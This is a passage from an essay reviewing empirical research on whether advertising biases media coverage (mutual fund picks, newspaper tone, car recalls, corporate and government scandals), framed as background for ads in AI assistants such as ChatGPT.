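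Printing costs fell in the same decades, while cities and competition between papers grew, and Gentzkow and colleagues say they can't tell which of these factors mattered most. Petrova's *Newspapers and Parties* (2011) separates the effect of advertising from other factors better, and finds that papers were more likely to be independent where advertising was more profitable. The 2009 working-paper version uses data on 7,319 newspapers from 1880 to 1885. A rise of one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation) in local advertising rates per reader made a paper 2.2 to 5.8 percentage points more likely to be independent. About a quarter of the papers in the data were independent, so the effect is modest but not trivial. The effect remains when fixed effects limit the comparison to changes within the same newspaper.

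Independent papers might have been able to charge more for ads, so reverse causation was a possible problem here too. Petrova therefore used local laws in Massachusetts. Some cities restricted outdoor advertising, which pushed advertisers towards newspapers, and some restricted handing out newspapers and handbills, which made newspaper ads less profitable. A scandal over a patent-medicine ad painted on a rock near Niagara Falls had prompted these laws, so they probably had little to do with local demand for independent papers. Advertising still increased independence in this test, but the size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The estimates are 6 to 10 points without Boston and 44 to 73 points with it, and the smaller sample has only 128 observations.

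Party politics still influenced whether papers were independent. Independent papers were rarer in county seats, where parties had more printing contracts to hand out, and new papers were more often partisan in the presidential election years of 1880 and 1884. Larger audiences don't fully explain papers' independence. Independent dailies had more readers than partisan ones, but independent weeklies had fewer, and weeklies made up about 90% of the sample.

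The papers may have exchanged one patron for another. Washington Monthly describes advertisers as "a more lucrative patron" in its account of Petrova's findings. Petrova measured independence from parties, so a paper in her data could criticise both parties and still ignore complaints about the department store that bought its back page. The model also depends on readers noticing what is missing. If they don't, C is close to zero and more advertising revenue per reader doesn't make the paper more likely to print the story. Petrova notes that more advertising revenue could even make matters worse, because it grows with the audience, and a larger audience is worth more to an interest group that wants to influence it.

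The history is also a poor match for AI assistants, because their main alternative to advertising is subscriptions. Subscribers pay for useful answers, whereas political parties paid newspapers to slant the news. Advertising would make an assistant more independent only if it replaced funding from a patron with a stronger interest than advertisers in slanting the answers, such as a government or an owner with political aims.

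### Ads and people who cannot subscribe

OpenAI's main public reason for carrying ads is that they fund access for people who can't or won't subscribe. Fortune's *OpenAI to begin putting ads in ChatGPT* (2026) notes that running the most advanced models is very expensive, and OpenAI counted 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users by October. Free users who turn ads off lose some tools, such as image generation, and get fewer messages. Ads may therefore determine how much help a student who can't afford a subscription can get. OpenAI argued in its January principles that access to AI will shape whether the technology expands opportunity or reinforces existing divides.

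In October 2024, Altman's plan was for richer users' subscriptions to fund free access for everyone else. At Harvard that month, he called ads a "last resort" and said they "fundamentally misalign" users' incentives with the company's, as Tubefilter's *OpenAI’s CEO said ads were a “last resort” business model* (2026) reports. The August figures suggest that subscriptions could still fund much of this access. ChatGPT Go costs $8 a month in the United States, or $96 a year, while ads were bringing in about $1 a year per weekly user. One Go subscriber therefore brought in roughly as much as the ads shown to a hundred average users, though many countries did not yet have ads.

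The case for access supports accepting ads even if they cause some bias, but it gives no reason to believe that ads don't affect the answers. It could also make independence harder to protect. Once ads pay for a free service that a billion people use, a fall in ad revenue means tighter limits for the people who can least afford to subscribe. A manager could then argue that a small change that helps sell ads is needed to keep the service free.

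## Whether advertisers get more praise and more recommendations in the press

Companies that advertise in a publication often get more coverage in it, and more favourable coverage, than companies that don't. Researchers have found this for mutual funds, fashion labels and thousands of companies on the American stock market. They have had more trouble showing that the advertising causes the difference.

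The American personal finance magazine *Money* used to publish a yearly list of 100 recommended mutual funds, which pool investors' savings to buy shares or bonds. Reuter and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Do Ads Influence Editors?*, compared the lists from 1998 to 2002 with what each fund company had spent on ads in *Money* over the previous 12 months. In an average year, 83.8% of the companies that had spent more than $1 million had at least one fund on the list, against 7.2% of those with no recorded spending. Much of that gap exists because big advertisers usually run more funds and so have more chances of making the list. The gap is smaller when individual funds are compared.

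| Company's ad spending in *Money*, previous 12 months | Share of its funds on the list |
|---|---|
| None recorded | 1.3% |
| Under $100,000 | 1.1% |
| $100,000 to $500,000 | 1.3% |
| $500,000 to $1 million | 1.9% |
| Over $1 million | 3.0% |

A fund from one of the biggest advertisers was still more than twice as likely to make the list as a fund from a company that bought no ads. The magazine may have been favouring its advertisers, but the biggest advertisers may also have run better funds, since a company with a good product has more reason to advertise it. Readers' tastes could also explain the link. Reuter and Zitzewitz imagine a magazine called *Muscle Cars* that carries more ads from General Motors than from Toyota and gives GM better reviews. The magazine may simply prefer muscle cars, and GM may advertise there because the readers do too.

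Reverse causation is a real possibility, because praise seems to attract ads. Reuter and Zitzewitz found that fund companies tended to spend more in a publication after it praised their funds and less after it criticised them. In slides for a 2006 conference, they mention Janus, a fund company that pulled its ads from the magazine *SmartMoney* after an article headlined "Is Janus Losing Its Touch?". Janus said it pulled them because the article was full of errors.

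Editors who deny favouring advertisers may be telling the truth, but an editor who had given in to pressure would have good reason to deny it too, so their answers don't settle the matter. *Money*'s managing editor, one of several editors questioned for a 1996 article, replied that "the business side has no say in editorial content". *A Friendly Turn* (Focke, Niessen-Ruenzi and Ruenzi, 2014) cites a survey in which 70% to 90% of American newspaper editors had experienced pressure from advertisers, and the great majority said they didn't give in.

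### How fixed effects and timing help

Suppose Pellow's, the invented supermarket chain, buys no newspaper ads in March and advertises only in the Harbour Post in April. Also in April, inspectors find rats in the chain's main warehouse. A researcher counts the negative words per 100 words in articles about Pellow's in the Post and in a second invented paper, the Inland Courier.

| | March | April | Change |
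|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour Post (ads in April) | 2.0 | 2.3 | +0.3 |
| Inland Courier (no ads) | 1.8 | 2.4 | +0.6 |

The Post's count rose by 0.3, but the Courier's rose by 0.6, which suggests that the rats, not the ads, made the coverage harsher. Without the ads, the Post's count would probably have risen by 0.6 as well, to 2.6 instead of 2.3, so the estimated effect of the ads is a reduction of 0.3.

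This comparison uses two kinds of fixed effect. Comparing both papers in the same month controls for everything about Pellow's itself, including its size, quality and rat problem, because these are the same for both papers. Comparing each paper with its own earlier coverage controls for any lasting bias it has for or against Pellow's.

The method can't control for a change that affects only one company at one paper. If Pellow's opened a large shop in the Post's town in April, it would want to advertise there, and the Post would probably run a favourable story about the new jobs even without the ads.

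Timing helps distinguish ads buying praise from reverse causation, where praise attracts ads. Ads should come before favourable articles in the first case and after them in the second. Researchers can test for both at once by using past ads and coverage to predict this week's ads and coverage. A product launch can still mislead them if the company books its ads before the reviews appear, because the launch prompts both.

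### Mutual funds in three magazines and two newspapers

Reuter and Zitzewitz chose mutual funds because anyone can look up a fund's fees and past returns, whereas a wine or fashion critic may like a product for good reasons that no dataset records. They bought monthly estimates of what each fund company spent on ads in each publication, and they collected mentions of funds by hand for 1996 to 2002. They went through every article about funds in *Kiplinger's Personal Finance* and *SmartMoney* and sorted about 3,200 mentions into positive and negative. They used the yearly list from *Money* and one regular column each from the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*.

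They then estimated an equation of this form for each publication:

mention = α + γ × ads + β × Z + δ + ε

The left side is 1 if the publication recommends a fund in a given month and 0 otherwise. "Ads" is what the fund's company spent in that publication over the previous 12 months, so γ measures how much the spending helps. Z is other things that might earn a fund a mention, such as its fees, recent returns, size, inflows, rating from the research firm Morningstar and mentions in other publications. δ is a fixed effect for each type of fund in each month, so the equation compares a technology fund only with other technology funds in the same month. α is a constant, and ε is whatever the other terms don't explain.

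Z also includes the company's total advertising in all media, because heavy advertisers' funds seem to have qualities that appeal to reviewers regardless of advertising. The funds recommended by *Consumer Reports*, which accepts no ads, also came from companies that advertised more than average. Holding total advertising constant lets the equation test whether ads in *Money* improve a fund's chances in *Money* more than ads elsewhere do.

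In all three magazines, they did.

| Publication | Share of ad revenue from fund companies | Chance of a positive mention for an average fund | Added by $1 million of ads | Predicted picks that change without the effect of ads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Money* | 15% | 0.5% | 0.2 points | 8.5% |
| *Kiplinger's* | 28% | 0.08% | 0.1 points | 23% |
| *SmartMoney* | 16% | 0.2% | 0.2 points | 22% |
| *Wall Street Journal* | 3.8% | – | No effect | – |
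| *New York Times* | 1.1% | – | No significant effect | – |

Any one fund has only a small chance of a mention, because there are thousands of funds and few get one. In relative terms, $1 million of ads raised an average fund's chance by about 40% at *Money* and at least doubled it at the other two magazines. Ads explained more of the variation in recommendations than the funds' fees did, and about as much as their past returns.

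For the last column, Reuter and Zitzewitz used the equation to predict each magazine's picks twice, once with the effect of ads, γ, and once with γ set to zero. Eight or nine of the 100 funds on the *Money* list differed between the two predictions. The funds added because of ads would otherwise have just missed the list.

Ads in *SmartMoney* raised positive mentions of advertisers significantly more than negative ones. Readers' interest in advertisers doesn't explain this pattern very well, because if readers simply wanted to hear about the companies whose ads they saw, advertisers should have received more criticism as well as more praise. The ads didn't clearly protect advertisers from criticism, since the estimated drop in negative mentions was too small to distinguish from chance.

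Reuter and Zitzewitz also looked at companies that changed their advertising. Companies that began to advertise in *Money* in the six months before the list came out were more likely to appear on it than companies that didn't. New advertisers in *SmartMoney* also got more praise over the following six months. There was only weak evidence that companies lost favourable coverage when they stopped advertising in *Kiplinger's*. In another test, they predicted each company's spending in one magazine from its spending in the other two, to remove the effect of a company appealing especially to one magazine's readers. The results were similar, although this method wouldn't remove the effect if some companies appealed to the readers of all three.

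They conclude that advertising most likely caused the extra recommendations, but say they can't rule out other explanations without a source of variation in advertising unrelated to the funds. The two newspapers strengthen their case, because if ads in a publication were merely a sign of hidden quality, they should have predicted mentions in the newspapers too. The comparison isn't perfect, because the *Journal*'s column mixed good and bad news about funds and rarely recommended any.

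The bias may not have been deliberate. A former reporter at one of the magazines told Reuter and Zitzewitz that people there commonly picked funds by searching a database for those that met certain criteria, then choosing among the results partly by which companies had senior people available to quote. Large advertisers took more trouble to meet reporters when visiting the magazine's offices on business. A reporter could therefore favour advertisers without intending to or being told to.

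### What the bias cost readers

Investors acted on the recommendations. The three magazines published many positive mentions, and a fund that received one took in new money worth 7% to 8% of its assets over the next 12 months. A profile in the *New York Times* brought in about 15%.

Yet readers seem to have lost very little through the bias. Reuter and Zitzewitz used their equation to pick funds with and without the effect of ads, and found that the two sets had much the same later returns. This was partly because the recommendations weren't much use anyway. Funds that the three magazines praised did no better afterwards than the average fund of their type. *Consumer Reports* had no advertisers, and the American share funds it recommended did worse than average by 0.13 percentage points a month.

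Readers would have done better by picking the funds with the lowest fees, which beat the average fund by a statistically significant margin in the months and categories that *Kiplinger's* and *SmartMoney* covered. The magazines gave more weight to past returns, which make livelier articles and leave a wider choice of funds to recommend, including advertisers' funds. Reuter and Zitzewitz treat this as a legitimate, if poor, way to choose. But they point out that a focus on fees might make readers less responsive to ads for expensive funds. If the magazines neglected fees for that reason, the neglect was a form of advertiser bias that cost readers money.

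The size of the loss therefore depends on the product. When many funds are about equally good, swapping one for another does little harm. A magazine that recommended a dangerous car seat over a safe one, for the same amount of advertising, would do much more harm.

### Forty-one newspapers, week by week

In their 2014 conference slides, Focke and colleagues compared how two newspapers covered General Motors when it was about to leave bankruptcy on 10 July 2009. The Memphis *Commercial Appeal*, which got 18.65% of its revenue from GM, described the company as "a new kind of model, maybe even a profitable one". The *Wall Street Journal*, which got 2.50%, warned that GM's unwanted remnants "could languish in bankruptcy court for years".

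This is only an illustration, and it could mislead. The rest of their data shows that the *Journal* uses more negative words about companies than any of the 41 newspapers they went on to study, so it would probably have covered GM more negatively even if neither paper had carried car ads. A fair test has to allow for each paper's usual tone.

In their full analysis, Focke and colleagues matched each company's weekly ad spending in each newspaper to 1.57 million articles about 4,009 companies, published between 1999 and 2012. They measured tone by counting words from a standard list of negative financial terms, which made up 1.86% of the words in an average article. Counting words doesn't distinguish fair criticism from unfair criticism, and it misses anything a reporter leaves out, but it applies the same standard to every paper.

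They first used fixed effects for each company in each week and for each newspaper. When a company spent $100,000 in a newspaper over four weeks, the paper published 11.1% more articles about it in the following week, and the share of negative words fell by 3.07%. An average article has about 800 words, of which about 15 are negative, so the fall amounts to roughly half a word per article. Across all company news, though, it is nearly as large as the 3.78% shift in tone that goes with a typical swing in economic growth.

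Their stricter version adds a fixed effect for each pairing of company and newspaper, as in the Pellow's example. Both effects shrink but remain statistically significant. They estimate that $100,000 now buys about 1.6% more articles and a 1.5% fall in negative words.

Focke and colleagues call these figures a lower bound, because a company that spends the same amount every week adds nothing to the estimate, however well the newspaper treats it. Much of the original 11.1% might be a reward for these steady advertisers, or it might equally reflect a newspaper's natural interest in certain companies, such as a large local employer that also happens to advertise, and the data can't separate the two explanations.

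Past advertising predicted more favourable articles, but favourable articles did not predict more advertising. This is what one would expect if the ads influenced the tone. Advertising and the number of articles each predicted the other, though the link from ads to later coverage was stronger. Reverse causation therefore probably explains part of the finding that advertisers get more articles, but there is little sign of it in the finding that they get more favourable ones.

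Smaller studies in Europe also found that advertisers get more coverage. *What do ads buy?* (Gambaro and Puglisi, 2009) found that Italian newspapers wrote more about a company when it bought more ads from them, after allowing for fixed differences between papers and between companies. Coverage also rose the day after a company issued a press release, and it rose most in the papers where the company bought the most ads. According to Focke and colleagues, the published version of this research covers 13 companies and six newspapers, and a Belgian study with a similar result covers 57 companies and eight newspapers.

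In local American papers, $100,000 of ads cut negative words by 4.83%, compared with 2.42% in the four national papers. The bias was also about 60% smaller in the papers with the most complex language than in those with the simplest. Focke and colleagues take complex language as a sign that readers want detailed and accurate news, though it could indicate many other things about a paper.

Focke and colleagues found that advertising was associated with a kinder tone at *USA Today* and the *New York Times*, but not significantly at the *Wall Street Journal* or the *Washington Post*. All four published more articles about their advertisers. The result for the *Times* conflicts with Reuter and Zitzewitz, who found no such link there, most likely because they examined one weekly column about funds, while Focke and colleagues had more than 140,000 *Times* articles about companies of every kind.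 Across the 41 papers, the tone softened mostly in reports of bad news.

### Wine, clothes and cars

Product reviews allow a simpler test when two publications judge the same product and only one takes ads. *Wine Spectator* sells advertising and *Wine Advocate* doesn't. Reuter (2009), in *Does Advertising Bias Product Reviews?*, used the *Advocate*'s scores as a measure of each wine's quality and tested whether advertisers' wines scored higher in the *Spectator* than those scores would predict.

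Advertisers' wines had a raw average score of 87.50 in the *Spectator*, and other wines 87.58, according to The Wine Economist's *Do Advertised Wines Get Higher Ratings?* (2009). The blog concluded that advertised wines don't get higher ratings. But once Reuter adjusted for the *Advocate*'s scores, advertisers' wines scored just under one point higher. Both results can be true if the *Advocate* rated advertisers' wines somewhat lower than the others, which would make an equal score in the *Spectator* generous.

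A one-point gap could also arise if the *Spectator*'s critics like the style of wine that big advertisers make. The *Spectator* says that its critics taste blind, so any favouritism would have to enter another way, perhaps by giving advertisers' wines a second tasting when the first goes badly. In an early version of the research, such retastings accounted for about half of the gap, but in the published version Reuter found only weak evidence for them. He also found that advertisers were no more likely to win the magazine's awards than other wines with the same scores. He concludes that the magazine largely protects its reviewers, although advertising may have a small influence.

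Fashion magazines appear to keep advertising and editorial much less separate. In *Media Coverage Is for Sale*, Rinallo summarises his study with Suman Basuroy, which covered 291 Italian fashion companies and the magazines of 123 publishers in Italy, France, Germany, Britain and the United States. A company's coverage was roughly proportional to its ad spending. The link was stronger in specialised fashion magazines than in general ones, which Rinallo attributes to the general magazines' wider range of advertisers.

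Small companies struggled to get noticed even when they advertised heavily, and innovative ones got more coverage for their money, so editors were still using some judgement about what was interesting. Quality is much harder to measure for a dress than for a mutual fund. A label with a strong season may buy more ads and deserve more pages, and control variables can only partly allow for that. In a later study with more data, Rinallo, Basuroy and colleagues found that advertising was an important factor in which products appeared in editorial pages, across countries and publishers. They worry most about companies that advertise heavily to make up for poor products, because readers then see a weak product recommended in both the ads and the editorial pages.

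Dewenter and Heimeshoff studied reviews in a leading German car magazine. After correcting for the possibility that ads and scores influence each other, they found that manufacturers that advertised more got higher test scores.

### Local companies and local papers

In June 2004, the May department store company of St. Louis agreed to buy a rival chain, Marshall Field's. The *St. Louis Post-Dispatch* quoted May's chief executive calling it "a banner day for May". The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the price was well above what even the most optimistic analysts had predicted. Gurun and Butler (2012) open *Don't Believe the Hype* with this example, then test whether it is typical, using the first paragraphs of more than 330,000 stories from eight local papers, the *Journal* and a newswire.

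Local papers were less negative about companies with headquarters within 100 miles, after allowing for the news itself. In stories about the same company in the same month, they used about half a negative word fewer per 100 words, compared with an average of 1.7 negative words per 100 across all outlets. This difference is far larger than the one Focke and colleagues found for ads.

Local pride could explain it, and so could a wish to please readers who work for the company. Gurun and Butler tested the second idea and found that companies with more employees relative to the local population got harsher coverage. Advertising fitted better, since companies that spent more in local papers got kinder coverage. However, the data had a serious gap, because it recorded each company's total spending on local newspapers but not which papers got the money.

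Newsworthy companies may also advertise more, so Gurun and Butler replaced each company's own spending with the average for its industry. The estimated effect of local ads more than tripled, and the effect of national ads nearly disappeared. Industries that advertise heavily in local papers, such as department stores, may also get friendlier local coverage for other reasons, so this result does not prove causation, although Gurun and Butler believe it does.

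Better evidence comes from the arrival of the classified ads website Craigslist in Pittsburgh and St. Louis in October 2003. Craigslist began to take the small ads that local papers had relied on, which made the papers more dependent on corporate advertisers for reasons unrelated to how they covered those companies. Afterwards, the link between a company's ad spending and favourable local coverage grew stronger in both cities. Only two papers were affected, so something else that happened in those cities at the time could be responsible.

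Readers who trusted flattering local coverage of companies may have lost more than readers did with mutual funds. An investor who bought the stocks with the least flattering local coverage and bet against those with the most flattering would have earned a risk-adjusted 5.52% a year. But that figure reflects all local slant, and advertising accounts for only some of it.

### Payments for coverage in France before 1914

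Before the First World War, companies paid French financial newspapers for coverage in their editorial columns, and commentators of the time complained about it. Bignon and Miscio tested whether these payments biased coverage of companies on the Paris stock exchanges (abstract reprinted in Elfenbein 2010, *Academic Study on Media Bias in Financial Newspapers*). The payments affected how much coverage companies got, but the companies that the papers promoted went on to perform well. The papers may have taken money mainly from companies they were willing to recommend anyway.

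This is consistent with the result for mutual funds, where advertisers' funds did about as well as those they displaced. In both cases the publication had plenty of acceptable companies to choose from, so it could favour advertisers without giving readers noticeably worse advice.

### How large the effect is, and how much of it is causal

Advertising seems to have decided more than a fifth of the recommendations in two of the magazines, but it removed only half a negative word from an average newspaper article. Much of this difference comes from what each study counted. When dozens of funds are nearly tied for a place on a list, a slight preference for advertisers decides which of them get on it, whereas in a news article it changes a word or two. An assistant that answers a shopping question with three products is also making a short list, so a small bias could matter more there than in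 the wording of a news story.

The effect also tends to be larger where a publication depends more on one industry. It appears in magazines that got 15% to 28% of their ad revenue from fund companies, but not in fund columns at newspapers that got less than 4%. Fashion magazines show the same contrast between specialist and general titles. But specialist magazines differ from national newspapers in other ways. Reuter and Zitzewitz suggest that the magazines have less reputation to lose, and that journalists who mind bias less may be more willing to work at publications that profit from it.

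Some publications show no effect on tone, and the most recent study adds to that evidence. In *Advertiser bias in business news* (2026), Zepke and Pollach coded how favourably British newspapers framed companies in business stories, for instance whether a report on a company's results presented it as succeeding or struggling. They compared this with how important each company was to the paper as an advertiser. One tabloid framed its more important advertisers more favourably, but there was no significant relationship across the daily papers as a whole. Zepke and Pollach warn that unfounded assumptions about bias could further erode trust in the press.

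Their result is compatible with a small bias. An effect of half a word per article is easy to miss without a very large sample, like the almost one million weekly observations Focke and colleagues had. But the result counts against the idea that large advertisers routinely get glowing business coverage in British papers.

The stricter test by Focke and colleagues comes closest to an experiment. It examines whether a company's coverage in a newspaper changed along with its spending there. The result supports a causal effect on tone, as does the timing, but the effect is about half the size of their main estimate. For the number of articles, the estimate falls to about a seventh of the main one, and some of that may reflect reverse causation. The magazine studies report larger effects but do less to rule out other explanations. The evidence is therefore strongest for a small effect of advertising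 on newspapers' tone, and less certain for the much larger effect on which products magazines recommend.

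## Whether advertisers get less bad news

Praise is hard to interpret because readers and advertisers often want the same thing, as in the *Muscle Cars* example. Their interests conflict when the news is bad. If the brakes on a General Motors model can fail, its owners most need to know, while GM would prefer little coverage. If a newspaper writes less about the fault when GM buys more ads, it is probably not doing so to please its readers.

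Focke and colleagues also found a softer tone towards advertisers mainly in bad news. The difference was largest in articles that followed the worst fifth of profit surprises or a sharp fall in the share price. They found no sign that advertisers got extra praise for good news.

### Car safety recalls

In *Advertising Spending and Media Bias* (2017), a working paper later revised and published in *Management Science*, Beattie, Durante and colleagues studied car safety recalls in the United States between 2000 and 2014. The law requires manufacturers to write to the owners of faulty cars and repair the cars free, but many letters never arrive, for instance because the owner has moved or bought the car second-hand. A newspaper story can reach those owners, and can also tell readers how many cars have the fault, which the letters generally leave out.

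The data cover more than 1,800 recalls by the nine largest carmakers in the American market. Beattie and colleagues searched 115 daily newspapers for articles that contained "safety", "recall" and one of the carmakers' names, and found about 13,600. In any month, a newspaper had a 7.1% chance of publishing such an article about a given carmaker. Since each carmaker issued more than one recall a month on average, newspapers ignored most recalls, regardless of who advertised.

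They then estimated this equation:

coverage = α + θ₁ × log(ads) + θ₂ × owners + θ₃ × log(vehicles) + φ + ψ + ε

Coverage is 1 if the newspaper published at least one recall article about the carmaker that month, and 0 otherwise. A second version of the equation uses the number of articles instead. "Ads" is what the carmaker spent on advertising in that newspaper over the previous two years, "owners" is its share of the cars in the area, and "vehicles" is the number of cars recalled. φ is a fixed effect for each pairing of newspaper and carmaker, and ψ is a fixed effect for each month. The equation also controls for how many articles the newspaper publishes in a year. α is a constant and ε is the unexplained remainder.

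Without the controls, θ₁ is positive, meaning that newspapers with more of a carmaker's ads write more about its recalls. Carmakers advertise where many people drive their cars, and a recall is bigger news there. θ₁ becomes negative with fixed effects, which compare each newspaper only with itself, meaning that a newspaper writes less about a carmaker's recalls after that carmaker has advertised more.

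Ordinary changes in advertising spending have a small effect. Beattie and colleagues estimate that doubling a carmaker's advertising lowers the chance of any recall article, usually 7%, by 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points, a relative fall of 3% to 10%. The lowest estimate comes from the version with the most controls. The number of articles falls by a similarly small proportion. Spending has a larger effect for large advertisers. A one-standard-deviation increase in a large advertiser's spending reduces the number of recall articles at the average newspaper by 24%, though that is a much bigger change in spending than a doubling.

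Readers' interest has the opposite effect to advertising, as the test requires. When a carmaker's share of local cars rises by ten percentage points, the chance of a recall article rises by about three points. This makes the main finding more secure. If Toyotas became popular in a town, the local newspaper would probably get more Toyota ads and print more about Toyota recalls, so any such change that the controls miss would make the effect of the ads look smaller than it is.

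The measurements are rough. An article that mentions three carmakers counts for all three, even if only one had a recall, and the spending figures come from list prices, although regular advertisers often pay less. But the pattern also appears in the 54 individual recalls that each affected more than a million vehicles. Newspapers that had recently received more ads than usual from the carmaker were less likely to cover them. The gap was widest in the month after the recall. Beattie and colleagues suggest that in the month of the recall itself, a newspaper may feel obliged to report it as a public service.

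### Serious faults, rival newspapers and Craigslist

The working paper's estimates vary widely around the average. The table shows them converted into the effect, in percentage points, of doubling a carmaker's ads on the chance of a recall article.

| Comparison | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| Month with a recall for a serious fault / other months | −0.30 | −0.12 |
| Month with a recall of many vehicles / other months | −0.57 | −0.17 |
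| One or two newspapers in the area / three or more | −0.32 | +0.07 |
| After Craigslist arrived / before | −0.30 | −0.06 |

Newspapers held back most on recalls for serious safety faults, meaning those in parts such as the engine, brakes, steering or airbags, as opposed to seats or sunroofs. Readers have the most reason to want these stories, but the carmaker also has the most to lose from them.

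Where three or more newspapers shared an area, the effect disappeared. In the working paper's model, a newspaper leaves out bad news about an advertiser if the ads it gets in return are worth more than the readers it loses. Suppose the invented Harbour Post earns $100 a year from each reader. It has 50,000 readers if it covers recalls and 48,000 if it doesn't, so a carmaker can buy its silence with more than $200,000 of ads. Now suppose the Inland Courier sells in the same town, and readers see no other difference between the two. If neither covers recalls, each has 24,000 readers. If only the Post covers them, it gets all 50,000 and earns an extra $2.6 million, so the carmaker has to offer each newspaper $2.6 million, or $5.2 million in total. Real readers don't switch so readily, but the carmaker still has to pay a newspaper more to keep quiet when a rival might print the story.

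Craigslist reached different counties in different years, and it cost local newspapers about $5 billion between 2000 and 2007. After it arrived, carmakers' advertising was associated with a larger drop in recall coverage than before. This change appeared only at newspapers that had employed a classified ads manager in 2000, which probably had more classified ad income to lose. Gurun and Butler found a similar change in the tone of company news when Craigslist reached two cities. The recall study follows Craigslist's spread across the country, so a local event is a much less likely explanation for its result than for theirs.

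A carmaker's spending in one newspaper made no clear difference to recall coverage in another with the same owner, even when both were in the same area. This gives little support to Germano and Meier's model, which implies that an owner of several newspapers takes into account the advertising that all of them could lose.

The timing suggests a long relationship between newspaper and advertiser rather than a payment for each story. Only ads that ran between six months and two years before a recall had a clear effect. Carmakers that had spent heavily in each of the past 24 months also got less coverage than others with the same total spending, and the published version of *Advertising Spending and Media Bias* emphasises how regularly a carmaker advertised. Beattie and colleagues think newspapers may give little weight to recent ads because a carmaker that knows a recall is coming could buy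 them to influence coverage. They found no evidence that carmakers changed their spending in response to the coverage they got.

### Whether the missing stories cost lives

Beattie and colleagues also compared recall coverage with deaths in crashes, by state, carmaker and month. More articles were generally associated with more deaths, perhaps because reporters write more about deadly faults. The link was weaker in the month after a recall, which they interpret as a sign that some owners read the articles and had their cars repaired.

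However, the link between coverage and deaths was still positive after a recall, though weaker. In the version with the most controls, one more article goes with 0.086 more deaths in an ordinary month and 0.034 more after a recall. Because the test relates deaths to coverage, it doesn't directly show that advertising led to deaths. The same table links heavier advertising with more deaths, but that could be because a state with more Fords will have more fatal crashes in Fords, and Ford has good reason to advertise there. The evidence on deaths is at most "suggestive", the word used in the published version.

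### Corporate scandals

*Media Bias in Reporting on Corporate Scandals* (Stäbler and Fischer, 2020) examines how 77 leading outlets in the United States, Mexico, Germany, Britain and France covered 1,054 cases of corporate misconduct, such as pollution, corruption and poor treatment of workers. If an outlet had a close advertising partnership with the company, the chance that it reported the case fell by 45%, to as low as 9.5%. That implies a chance of about one in six without the partnership.

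This effect is much larger than the one for recalls, partly because a close partnership is a bigger difference than a doubled ad budget. What readers wanted is also less certain. Car owners clearly benefit from hearing about faulty brakes, but many readers may have little interest in a bribery case at a company they have never bought from.

A company can benefit even if only some outlets stay silent. The University of Cologne's *Corporate Social Irresponsibility* found that the average loss on the American stock market was $321 million when four or more American outlets reported a case, and that the market didn't react when fewer did. If five outlets would normally run the story, two holding back could save the company's shareholders a great deal of money.

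*Negative Shocks and Advertising Strategy* reports a similar pattern in Chinese newspapers. Coverage of companies involved in misconduct fell when they advertised heavily, compared with those that advertised less. The effect was stronger when the misconduct had happened outside the newspaper's own area, where it would lose fewer local readers by staying silent. Competition between newspapers weakened the effect, as it did for American recalls.

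In *Media Capture in China*, Mei, Strömberg and Wu found that companies involved in misconduct bought more newspaper ads than other companies. In their data, though, newspapers in more competitive markets were more open to this influence. The two results may be compatible, because one concerns the silence that companies got and the other the ads they bought. In the Harbour Post example, a second newspaper made silence much more expensive, so a company might spend more where there is competition and still get less silence for it. Competition may also leave newspapers shorter of money, which could explain the difference.

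### Cigarettes and climate change

According to Focke and colleagues, Weis and Burke found in 1986 that magazines that earned a large share of their revenue from tobacco companies reported less about smoking as a cause of lung cancer. Germano and Meier's model explains this kind of silence well. But tobacco companies had reason to advertise in magazines whose readers smoked, and smokers may not enjoy articles about lung cancer. Readers and advertisers could therefore both have wanted less of this coverage, a problem that the recall study avoids.

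Magazines also published some bad news about tobacco. In the year after the US Surgeon General's 1964 report linked smoking to lung cancer, magazine coverage of smoking and health rose by about 107%, according to *Coverage of skin cancer and recreational tanning in North American magazines*. The figure covers magazines in general, so those with the most tobacco advertising may still have written less than the rest.

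Graham Beattie, one of the researchers on the recall study, also examined climate coverage in 52 American newspapers. Beattie and colleagues write that ads from carbon-emitting industries reduced the amount of coverage and made its tone more sceptical. Readers' views complicate this result too. A newspaper in an oil town may carry oil company ads and also have many readers who work in the industry, some of whom would prefer sceptical coverage even without the ads.

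### When a government or party buys the ads

Governments are advertisers too, and corruption scandals are bad news for them. *Government Advertising and Media Coverage of Corruption Scandals* (Di Tella and Franceschelli, 2011) measured how much front-page space Argentina's four main newspapers gave to 101 government corruption scandals between 1998 and 2007. It compared this with the government's monthly ad spending in each newspaper. When spending rose by one standard deviation, about 260,000 pesos at 2000 prices, coverage fell by 0.23 of a front page that month.

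A left-wing government might place its ads in left-wing newspapers, which would criticise it less anyway. Di Tella and Franceschelli therefore compared each newspaper's coverage at different times under the same president. This cut the estimate by more than half, to 0.23 of a page. Government ads also had no clear link with coverage of scandals involving the police, the church or trade unions, as one would expect if the money bought protection only for the government.

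The ads had no reliable link with which newspaper broke a story or how long the others took to follow, but they were linked to how much space the scandal got. Sales may explain this. At the two largest newspapers, missing a scoop was associated with about 780,000 fewer copies sold, so it was safer to run a small story than to skip it.

Di Tella and Franceschelli also calculated whether a newspaper could profit from such an exchange, assuming the links are causal. The government would have to spend about 1.15 million pesos to remove one front page of corruption coverage, and the newspaper would lose about 2.07 million pesos in sales. The newspaper would therefore profit only if it saved at least 0.51 pesos in printing and other costs on each copy it didn't sell.

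They claim only a correlation. The government may have preferred not to place its ads next to corruption stories, or the stories may have attracted readers and then private advertisers, whose ads left less room for the government's. The case of the newspaper *Río Negro* is easier to interpret. In December 2002 it published articles about a bribery scandal that implicated the governor of Neuquén province, and the province began withdrawing its ads that month. Argentina's Supreme Court ruled in 2007 that the province had violated the newspaper's right to free speech.

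Party advertising seems to have had less influence in Austria. Researchers who studied the 2013 general election compared about 1,300 newspaper ads by parties with some 4,200 articles in seven newspapers. Overall, they found no statistically significant evidence that parties that advertised more got a kinder tone, more mentions or more attention to their chosen topics. One newspaper showed an effect on tone and another on mentions, but with three tests for each newspaper, about one of the 21 would look significant by chance. Each of these tests also had only seven observations, so it could easily have missed a real effect.

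A more serious allegation followed in October 2021, when prosecutors raided the Austrian chancellery and finance ministry (Bauquelin, 2021, *The Kurz corruption scandal exposes Austria's press freedom problems*). They suspected the inner circle of the chancellor, Sebastian Kurz, of using public money to pay for polls skewed in his favour. They also suspected that a major tabloid had received lucrative government ads for publishing the polls and other flattering coverage. Kurz and everyone else under investigation denied wrongdoing.

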